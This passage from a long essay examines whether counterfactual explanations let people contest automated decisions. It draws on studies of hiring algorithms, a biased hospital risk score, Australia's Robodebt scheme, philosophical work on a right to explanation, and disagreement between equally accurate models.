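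In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates across five jobs, then added signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. Average scores and shortlists stayed within the limits the team had set, but two measures of ranking gave borderline results. One of those results came from the neutral version, which had no added signal, so at least some of the change in ranking was probably noise. The team tested a representative ranking program rather than a product in use, and most of its members work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

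### When outcome statistics are enough

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a system in use. The company pymetrics had candidates play online games and used the results to recommend some of them to employers. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over their findings.

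They applied the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment guidelines. Under this rule, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Ana's lender has selection rates of 40 and 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.67. It would fail the test with 50 applicants in each group, but with 20 in each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

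Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the guidelines' test. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data, even after correcting for the number of tests. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Pooling hid the pattern because a large gap in one position can disappear when combined with small or opposite gaps in many others.

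The researchers found this without explaining any individual decision, and counterfactual explanations might have made it harder to see. A candidate told that a slightly different game result would have led to a recommendation would have had no reason to think of race. But outcome statistics require information about groups, and only 40 per cent of applicants had reported their race. The statistics also don't show which of the many game measurements produced the gap, which pymetrics would have to know to fix it.

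## Which systematic errors do comparisons over inputs miss?

Counting who received recommendations was enough to reveal a problem at pymetrics, but counting can fail when a system predicts the wrong thing. One American hospital used software that selected Black patients for extra care at a higher rate than White patients, yet passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Counterfactual explanations also miss this kind of error, because they change a person's data and leave the rest of the system as it was, including its target (the quantity it predicts) and the way it calculates its inputs.

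### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools.

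The study linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 to their diagnoses, test results and costs. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

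Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the threshold for the top 3 per cent, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

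The software was designed to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their needs.

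Suppose a Black patient just missed the top 3 per cent. The hospital could truthfully tell her that the software would have put her forward if she had cost $2,000 more last year. She might wonder why cost mattered, but nothing in the explanation would suggest that Black patients cost less than other patients who are equally ill. Changing her race and rerunning the software wouldn't change the result, because race isn't an input.

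Selection rates would also have raised no concern under the four-fifths rule. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those automatically put forward, which makes them about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to be in that group. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group to 46.5 per cent.

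Doctors made the final choices, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if doctors had chosen those with the most predicted illness.

### A debt calculated from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme made no predictions. From 2015, the government compared the incomes that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records covered a whole year. The government spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and, where this average was higher than the reported income, claimed that the person had been overpaid.

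An invented example, with simplified benefit rules, shows what went wrong. Mia, a student, earned $26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of full-time work. In the other 13 fortnights she earned nothing, correctly reported no income and received a benefit of $600 per fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $300. Averaging gives Mia an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by $350. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × $350 = $4,550, although she owes nothing.

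At least two counterfactual explanations of this debt are true:

- If Mia had earned $7,800 in the year instead of $26,000, she would have had no debt.
- If she had reported an income of $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, she would have had no debt.

The first includes the income on file, so Mia can check it, but that figure is correct and the fault is in how the system uses it. The second suggests that she failed to declare some of her income, when the report it describes would have been false. Government lawyers seem to have reasoned the same way. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme criticised internal legal advice for apparently assuming that anyone with a debt from averaging must have failed to report a change in income.

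Suppose that Leo earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, received benefits in the same 13 fortnights as Mia and reported no income. The system has the same figures for both and calculates the same debt, but only Leo owes it. No comparison of their inputs could explain the difference, because the system has no record of when they earned their money.

Averaging overstates income in some fortnights and understates it in others, but these errors don't cancel out, because people claim benefits when they earn little, and those are the fortnights in which the average is too high. For people with irregular work, the error therefore recurs in the same direction. Professor Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on the website Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

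According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the Royal Commission, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Many of them never received even a misleading explanation. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee that the letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and that staff couldn't explain it either.

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September 2026, parliament passed the bill described in OPAX's *Knox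 Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), which protects the latest compensation payments. About 125,000 people will receive these payments tax-free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### Explanations that look beyond the model

The fact that the hospital's software predicted cost does not explain why Black patients cost less. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that some outputs need a socio-structural explanation, which refers to the institutions, norms and distribution of resources around the model.

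In an example from Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She wrote an original and thoughtful exam, but that doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have written one. She got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher had allowed only one A.

The hospital's top 3 per cent works similarly. If the patient who just missed the threshold had cost $2,000 more, she would have entered the group and pushed someone else out. Even if every patient received an explanation of this kind, the explanations together could not show how all the sick patients might get help.

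Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the lower costs of Black patients to a history of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment. Obermeyer and colleagues list more specific possibilities. All the patients in their study had insurance, but poorer ones may still struggle to travel to a clinic or get time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial that assigned doctors at random, Black patients accepted more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

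However, a structural explanation can't replace an explanation of the software. A tool that predicted illness could have selected quite different patients in the same unequal society. But a structural explanation can suggest where the next error might be. Doctors have to see patients before they can diagnose them, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), despite being sicker. A count of diagnoses might therefore understate their needs too.

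Smart and Kasirzadeh's paper describes an invented hiring model that deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Of the women who apply, 40 per cent have gaps, averaging 2.5 years. Of the men, 10 per cent have gaps, averaging one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.10 points for female applicants and 0.01 for male applicants. A woman and a man with gaps could both be told, correctly, that they would have ranked higher without them. A structural explanation also includes the reason women take more of these breaks, which is that society expects them to do most of the childcare. It gives the company a reason to change the rule, for example by limiting how much continuous experience can count or by having someone review these rankings. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations take sociological expertise, which many developers lack, and that they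 aren't useful in every case.

In *A Genealogical Approach to Algorithmic Bias*, Ziosi, Watson and Floridi (2024) propose that researchers treat algorithmic bias as evidence of the conditions that made it possible, as well as a fault to correct afterwards. They call an account of such conditions a genealogy. In their main example, segregation in American cities limited some residents' access to credit, insurance and education. Poverty and defaults followed, and lenders now use the same residents' postcodes to predict who will default.

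For Ana, a contrast mentions only her address, whereas a genealogy would also cover how her district came to have a bad record, if it has one. Ziosi and colleagues also think that explanations should give developers something to act on, such as evidence that a postcode is a proxy for race, instead of leaving the people who suffer discrimination to solve the problem. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly warn that even when a model is fair, advice to an individual can divert attention from those responsible. With COMPAS, they suggest, those responsible probably include the police, whose practices in a neighbourhood affect who gets arrested.

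The genealogical approach lacks a rule for deciding when a list of conditions is complete or how much each one mattered. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the methods they discuss supply evidence of social disparities, not proof, and they suggest checking that evidence through qualitative research with the affected communities.

### Bias a system adds and injustice it mirrors

What anyone should do about a bias depends partly on whether the system created it. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (2025), use a classification by the mathematician Paola Lopez that distinguishes three cases:

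- **Technical bias:** the data misrepresent reality for a reason unrelated to structural inequality. An example is using figures from before the Covid pandemic to predict employment after it.
- **Socio-technical bias:** the data misrepresent reality because of structural inequality. Developers can correct this within the system, and the people affected may have a legal claim.
- **Societal bias:** the data are accurate, but the reality they describe is unjust. Correcting the system can't remove the injustice, which calls for political change.

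Lopez's example of societal bias is a model that the Austrian employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. It gave negative weight to being a woman, having care responsibilities and coming from outside the EU. The service reserved its support for people with medium chances, so someone accurately predicted to face discrimination could be denied help. The injustice then lies more in how the service uses the prediction than in the prediction itself, which Lopez points out could instead be used to expose the inequality.

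The deduction for Ana's district could fall into either of the last two classes. If the district's residents repay as reliably as similar people elsewhere, but the lender's records make them look worse because debt collectors watch them more closely, the bias is socio-technical. If they actually repay less often because employers discriminate against them, it is societal. The lender's program deducts 10 points in both cases, so every contrast over its inputs is the same.

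The classification also depends on what the data are supposed to measure. The figures accurately recorded what the hospital's patients cost, so the bias would count as societal if cost is what they were meant to measure. If they were meant to measure need, the bias is socio-technical, because unequal access to care distorted them. Fahimi and colleagues admit that the line is hard to draw and that drawing it commits people to a particular version of reality. Their framework also omits technical bias. Robodebt would probably count as technical, since its averaging error did not come from inequality between legally protected groups, but the error did enormous harm to people on low incomes.

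### Contrasts between designs

A defender of contrastive explanations can reply that they aren't limited to inputs. "If the target had been illness instead of cost, the software would have selected more Black patients" also answers a contrastive question. Miller's definition already allows for this, because it includes explanations that cite a difference between two models' equations.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this contrast by training three new models that differed only in their target. None used race as an input. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

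| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They did this without establishing why Black patients cost less, so comparing designs can guide a correction even when the structural explanation is incomplete.

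But few people could make this comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues knew the software's target and had its inputs and outputs, the patients' race and, most importantly, medical records that measured illness separately from cost. With only the insurance costs, they could have confirmed that the software predicted costs well and found nothing wrong. They note that outsiders normally lack this access and can only guess at how a disparity arises.

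Even with the data, a contrast between designs is less certain for one patient than for a group. Retraining a model with the same target can change some individual decisions, so if a single model trained on a new target selected the patient, that would not prove that the old target was the reason she wasn't selected before. Someone would have to train several models for each target and compare how often they selected her.

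The choice of alternative matters as well. A manufacturer that wanted to defend its software could compare it with an even worse design. Health has no single correct measure, so someone has to argue that chronic conditions are a better target than avoidable costs for this programme, and the numbers in the table can be only part of that argument.

The corresponding contrast for Robodebt takes far less data. Mia could work out from her payslips that she would have owed nothing if the system had used her actual income in each fortnight, provided she knew that the government had averaged it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that the agencies involved document the assumptions behind such measures.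 Without this disclosure, someone has to guess which assumption to question, and a bad enough assumption may seem too unlikely to be worth checking. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but in ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

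## Must an explanation describe the mechanism for a person to contest a decision?

To dispute her debt, Mia needed to know that one step of the Robodebt calculation averaged her income over the year. Ana can show that her district led to the loan refusal without knowing any step of the lender's program, because she can compare her form with Ben's. Philosophers disagree about how much an organisation should have to tell people like Mia and Ana, and some doubt that it owes them any explanation.

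### Informed self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh opens *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Her first real example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify low-performing teachers. The city used the model's results in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain those results.

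Vredenburgh argues that K. and the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. People exercise it when they help shape the rules, plan their lives around them, or hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Recourse is a kind of planning, and contestation is a way of holding decision-makers to account. She thinks people have a strong claim to these abilities when an institution has power over them that they can't realistically avoid.

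To contest a decision, people need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule behind the decision and the main reasons for thinking the rule was appropriate and correctly applied. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, never received one and only heard from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that an applicant without a lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing, because non-experts find it hard to see that using a particular factor is objectionable. For example, someone who misses out on a job because of her credit score may not know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

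This argument supports telling people more than a contrast, but it doesn't require describing the whole mechanism. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs, how the code carries them out, and how the program ran on one occasion. Vredenburgh asks only for the rules. When campaigners publicised the averaging in Robodebt, people could correct their debts without finding out how the system had processed their own cases. For Ana, the rule "applicants from district 1 need 10 more points than others" would be enough, and it is true whether the program deducts points or raises the threshold.

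It may be impossible to describe a complicated model both briefly and accurately, and a misleading summary could make people feel they understand a decision when they don't. For Vredenburgh, how much an explanation must reveal depends on what the system distributes. If it distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, she would rule out a system so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. She would accept vaguer explanations for benefits, such as jobs, as long as those explanations leave all applicants equally well placed. Under her view, an institution might have to give up an accurate model because nobody can describe it.

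### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person it concerns receives information that gives her grounds to demand its revocation. They use "revocation" loosely, to include reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. They write "information" rather than "explanation" because some useful facts don't explain the decision. Learning that the model was very uncertain about Ana, for instance, would help her case without explaining why the lender refused her. The information also doesn't have to concern the model's internal logic, since the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in her data.

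Their definition uses what they call the triggering standard, under which a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review. They contrast it with an overturn standard, under which the information must be enough to reverse the decision. What counts as enough depends on the law or practice in question.

The two standards matter because different people can supply the evidence for each. Ana has to give someone a reason to look at her case. A reviewer with access to the program can then examine how it works, if necessary. The lender's letter therefore doesn't necessarily have to describe the mechanism just because somebody needs to know it.

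Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, similarly argues that people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it. He tentatively proposes that being able to challenge a system could substitute for understanding it. Some American defendants, for example, could not cross-examine the COMPAS risk score as they could a human witness. That complaint is about procedure and would stand however the software worked. But Walmsley also observes that discrimination in a single case is hard to confirm, because a decision-maker can usually offer another plausible reason. A right to object is therefore of little use to someone who has no evidence.

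### A forbidden factor

A contrast can supply that evidence when it identifies a factor that the decision-maker had no right to use. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations to work without revealing a model's internal workings, and hoped they would help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote develop this hope into a rule that a counterfactual is relevant to a challenge if the factor it changes is inadmissible under the applicable norms or law and the decision depends on that factor robustly enough to justify a review.

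The mechanism makes no difference to a complaint of racial discrimination, because the wrong is that race changed the outcome. If an employer would have hired Kenji had he been white, the employer cannot defend the decision by showing that race affected his score instead of the threshold.

The robustness condition matters more for some systems than for others. Ana's lender gets the same answer every time it runs her form. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so if its decision changes once after someone changes a name, that could be chance. Running both versions many times would show whether the name affects the decision, without anyone having to look inside the model.

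Cleo can't use such a contrast to complain about her 10-point deduction, because the lender would have refused her in either district. The argument also works only for factors already known to be inadmissible, and an address normally isn't one. Ana would have to argue that her address stands in for ethnicity or has no bearing on repayment, and for that she needs facts about the people in district 1 rather than more detail about the program.

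Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer sees the model's recommendation and then decides, a contrastive explanation of the recommendation does not show how the officer used it.

### The main reason or any unlawful one

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim first at understanding. On their view, someone who understands a decision can answer important questions about why it happened and what would have changed it, and knows which factors were central and which were peripheral. They illustrate this with a ripe apple falling from a tree. Ripening weakens the stem, and the Earth's gravity pulls the apple down. The moon's gravity also has a tiny effect, but offering it as the explanation would mistake a peripheral factor for a central one.

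They therefore think that a decision-maker should always give people the main reason for a decision. The decision-maker may also advise people on what to change, but should label this advice a recommendation. To prevent explanation hacking, researchers who develop an explanation method should register its assumptions in advance and keep to them, even when the result is unwelcome.

They don't provide a way to find the main reason. They suggest looking for factors that remain important across many people, or using causal models, and they accept that counterfactual methods may be unsuitable. Finding the main reason might sometimes require studying the mechanism, but the person would still receive only the result.

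Huang and Grote object that the main reason for a decision isn't always the one that matters in a challenge. Suppose a lender uses Ana's scoring formula but, instead of penalising a district, deducts 1 point for belonging to ethnic group B. An applicant from group B with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 40 − 10 − 1 = 29, and the lender refuses him. His debt lowered his score by 10 points and his ethnicity lowered it by 1, so by most measures debt was the main reason. But he would have got the loan if he had belonged to group A, and Huang and Grote think that is enough for him to contest the decision.

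Sullivan and Kasirzadeh could reply that they were comparing understanding with recourse and had largely set contestation aside. But they do say that explanations aimed at understanding would uncover bias if bias was among the core reasons, and in this example it isn't. Their approach still helps people who don't know what to suspect. An applicant who doesn't know that a bank counts age against him won't ask about it, but he might learn of it from the main reason. A lender that wanted to support challenges would have to give the main reason and report the result of changing each forbidden factor.

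### Why a factor counts

Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), accepts that naming a difference-maker can partly explain a decision, but argues that this is often too coarse. In one of her examples, a lender refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. The applicant may reasonably ask why loan history counts. A long history might be good evidence that someone borrows responsibly, or it might only be a sign of affluence. Basing the decision on affluence is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality.

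Another example is YouTube, which recommends videos similar to those a person has already watched. Suppose it recommends a conspiracy video because people who watch such videos are especially likely to keep watching for hours. Similarity is the difference-maker in both descriptions, but only the second reveals something troubling.

In such cases, Taylor argues, people need a reason explanation, which explains an action by citing the motives behind it. She doubts that automated systems can provide one, because a program, like a rain cloud, has no motives. The company behind the program may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. A right to such explanations would also require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If their decisions consistently favour the rich, for example, that is reason enough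 to act without first finding out why.

The loan-history example is a good objection to relying on contrasts alone, but describing the mechanism wouldn't answer the applicant's question either. Two lenders could run the same program, with the same deduction for district 1, when one added the deduction because its records showed more defaults there and the other because it wanted fewer customers from group B. A complete description of the code would be identical for both lenders, so we would have to question their managers or read their emails to tell them apart.

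Taylor's case against a right to explanation is also weaker where it depends on secrecy. She accepts that we could reasonably ask a secretive company for its reasons if it became more open, and a legal right is one way to make it more open. When a model learned from data, there may be no motive to discover, because nobody chose to count loan history, but the lender chose to use the model and we can ask it to defend the result. Such a defense is close to what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. If the lender can say only that loan history predicted repayment in the past, the applicant at least knows what she has to argue against.

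Outcomes are often better evidence about a system, as the recommendations at pymetrics showed. But a pattern among thousands of applicants doesn't show Ana whether the lender wrongly refused her. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's autonomy.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that explanations of single decisions are too narrow, at least for governments, but wants officials to justify their systems in public. She argues that a counterfactual explanation gives people power to reach their goals but also gives the state power over them. If a child protection system told parents they could get their child back if they moved house or stopped drinking, they would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question whether the change made sense. Publishing technical details would not help much, because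 most people would depend on experts to interpret them.

Pamuk lists five things that someone could justify:

1. why a particular person received a particular decision
2. why the rule or algorithm is justified
3. why the system aims to optimise a particular measure
4. how, and how well, its developers trained it to do so
5. how it affects society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical transparency address the first two. Pamuk wants officials to answer for the other three by standards that citizens set through politics, rather than by existing law alone.

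Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that predicted British pupils' A-level grades when the pandemic stopped them from sitting their exams. It used each school's past grades and its teachers' ranking of their pupils. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. Such a pupil might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed a higher rank in her school, which would have placed the burden on the people the system had treated most unfairly. The public instead benefited from learning that officials had designed the system to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. People could connect that choice to the results, and after protests two senior officials resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm was legal, so people had to contest it politically.

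This approach is weak because a well-justified system can still make a mistake about one person. Huang and Grote separate the justification of a model, which concerns everyone it affects, from the ability to contest one of its decisions. The decision-maker, with help from experts, has to show that the model is reliable, but the decision subject has to find the error in her own case. Pamuk's proposal also depends on an attentive public and on officials whom the public can punish. A few people with an unusual problem may not attract much attention, and a private lender doesn't face elections.

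Another of Pamuk's examples suggests that contrastive explanations can do more than she allows. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to find foreign students whose social media accounts appeared to support terrorist groups, and revoke their visas. In the first month and a half, 1,400 revocations were reported. Pamuk imagines the government telling a student that she would have kept her visa if she had removed certain phrases. She objects that this would discourage people from speaking freely and would not show whether the system was justified. But if the phrases were lawful political speech, the same explanation could be the student's best evidence that the government had punished her for something it arguably had no right to consider.

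### Doubts about the right to explanation

Some critics would give up on individual explanations as a general safeguard. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the combination of statistical skill and subject knowledge needed to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. They prefer to have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as with medicines. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT's 2025 summary, they argue that explanations are sometimes useful, but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

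The comparison with medicines is reasonable, since most patients take drugs without knowing how they work. But drugs are approved for patients in general. A patient who has a bad reaction needs someone to look at her own case, and the approval does not resolve her complaint. Huang and Grote make the related point that these alternatives leave out the individual's agency.

Individual explanations are expensive, especially when people need expert help to use them. They could also increase inequality, because privileged people are better placed to adjust their applications once they know what a model rewards. Vredenburgh considers the costs tolerable, partly because decision-makers would only have to state high-level rules and the reasons for them. British employers, for instance, already have to keep records of their reasons for disciplining staff. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is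 too much, and the answer may well differ between a mortgage and a film recommendation.

### A double standard for machines?

A further objection is that we ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people can be and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Young (2022) reports that, in psychology, Bonezzi and colleagues similarly trace the double standard to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people make decisions.

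In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. It could fail because both the human and the machine might be too opaque.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor also cites, defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. For instance, they think that when a technical detail causes a device to malfunction, we can't understand what went wrong without an explanation of the device's design. They also mention a possible reason for treating people more leniently, which is that humans, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive questions about how they think.

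Pamuk adds that automation can remove the official people could have argued with. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the existing human standard for this reason among others. The public agency would remain responsible for each decision, and people could ask about its rationale in ordinary language even if the calculation was not mathematically transparent. This works only if somebody at the agency has a rationale. An official who passes on a program's output may have none to give, or may invent a plausible one.

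Anyone who demands the full mechanism behind every automated decision can fairly be accused of a double standard. If a loan officer had refused Ana, nobody would have asked how the officer's brain worked. But we would have expected the officer to give a reason, so the accusation doesn't excuse a lender from giving one when it uses software. The lender can also rerun Ana's form with a different district, whereas an officer who reconsidered her application would remember the first decision.

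### Which challenges need the mechanism

How much a person has to know depends on what she thinks went wrong:

| Complaint | What would support it | Is the mechanism needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depended on a forbidden factor | A contrast that changes that factor | No |
| The data are wrong | The recorded data | No |
| The general pattern doesn't fit this person | The factor that mattered and a relevant fact about the person | Usually not |
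| The system predicts the wrong thing | Its target and independent evidence of what it should measure | No |
| The calculation is wrong | A description of the faulty step | Yes, that step |
| A forbidden factor counted but didn't change the decision | Its effect on the score or on another internal value | Yes, in part |

Even when a person needs to know the mechanism to contest a decision, they seldom need much detail. Mia needed one sentence about averaging. Cleo would need to know that her score would have been 28 instead of 18 in another district. That difference may or may not give her a valid complaint.

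The reviewer may sometimes need to know more than the person does. If the lender accepts that the district shouldn't count, it can approve Ana by running her form as if she lived in district 0, without finding the line of code responsible. But its engineers have to find that line to treat future applicants properly. If they mistook a separate threshold for a deduction, they might lower the general threshold and leave the penalty in place.

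With a neural network, they might never find the equivalent of that line. The lender could still reverse Ana's refusal, but it would have trouble showing that the same thing wouldn't happen to the next applicant from her district.

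## What evidence other than an explanation can overturn a decision?

A contrastive explanation may not give the lender enough reason to reverse Ana's refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a clash between an explanation and common sense shows only that there is an error somewhere near the person's case, and they recommend looking for other evidence. Equally good models may disagree about the person, the record may contain a mistake, or the person may know something relevant that the model didn't use. They again judge the decision by the lender's own standard.

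### Models that disagree

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model trained on past loans. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices produce different models. The lender trains 100 models that predict repayment equally well overall and picks one at random. That model rejects Ana's application, but 30 of the 100 would have approved it, a disagreement called predictive multiplicity.

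Theorem 4 sets a lower limit on the chance of a wrong decision in such a case:

- If Ana's data justify an approval, the 70 models that refuse her are wrong.
- If her data justify a refusal, the 30 models that approve her are wrong.

Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong about Ana, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This minimum is always the smaller of the two shares of models. The theorem assumes that the lender has Ana's data right and has no good reason to prefer the model it picked. A small set of models tends to understate the minimum. If models in general split evenly over Ana and the lender trained only two, they would agree half the time, and the lender would then see no conflict.

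However, 30 per cent is the chance of an error before the lender picks a model, not the chance that Ana's refusal is wrong. If her data justify a refusal, only the models that approve her are wrong, and the lender didn't use one of those. The limit would also be 30 per cent if 70 of the 100 models had approved her, although she would then have a much better case. A lender that reports disagreement should therefore say what the other models decided.

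Models may also disagree because of uncertainty that no model could remove. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, created artificial data in which half the cases had effectively random labels. Models trained on fresh samples split about evenly over those cases, although the labels contained no pattern they could have missed. If the 100 models put Ana's chance of repaying between 78 and 82 per cent, and the threshold is 80, she is a borderline case. If they put it anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent, the lender knows very little about people like her, which is a better reason to review her case.

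A lender can also hide disagreement between models by training them all on the same data. When Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 models on the same sample, the models behaved alike even where the labels were random. Training just 200 models on random resamples of the data revealed most of the conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues' definition keeps the dataset fixed, so a lender could follow it and truthfully report that its models agree. A lender can also dispute which models count as "equally good". Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, so a lender could reply that the 30 models in Ana's favour were just worse.

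Agreement among models doesn't show that a decision is right, either. If the lender's records make people in district 1 look less reliable than they are, all 100 models may learn to penalise the district and refuse Ana. Comparing models can find arbitrary decisions, but it can miss a systematic error completely.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models could agree much more often in practice than in the theoretical worst case. They used records of about 17,500 releases to study RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. For cases where the models differ, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them predicts. Under that rule, Ana would get her loan. But adding a model to the set can create approvals and never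 remove them, so someone would have to fix the set in advance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) favours combining models and letting them abstain when they conflict, which would leave Ana's case to a person.

### A mistake in the record

Theorem 5 assumes that the model makes the right decision whenever its data are right. Under this assumption, if a person proves that her record is wrong and the model decides differently on the corrected record, the original decision was wrong.

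The applicant whose debt a clerk typed as 21 instead of 12 has grounds to overturn the refusal, because the correction raises the score from 27.5 to 32. If Ana discovered that she owed 6 instead of 12, her score would rise only from 22 to 25 and the refusal would stand. People therefore need to see their records and find out how the model scores the corrected version.

A lender can hardly deny that its model is right without rejecting the model, so this assumption is weaker than it sounds. But it limits what a correction can achieve. Mia's annual income was accurate in the Robodebt records, so she had nothing to correct. If Ana had moved to district 0 before applying, updating her address would have got her the loan but left the deduction in place for her old neighbours.

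Some entries have no single correct value. A self-employed applicant in district 0 who owes 12 needs an income of 36. If he averaged 34 over the past year and 38 over the past three years, both figures are correct, and the lender's choice of period decides his case.

### Facts the model never considered

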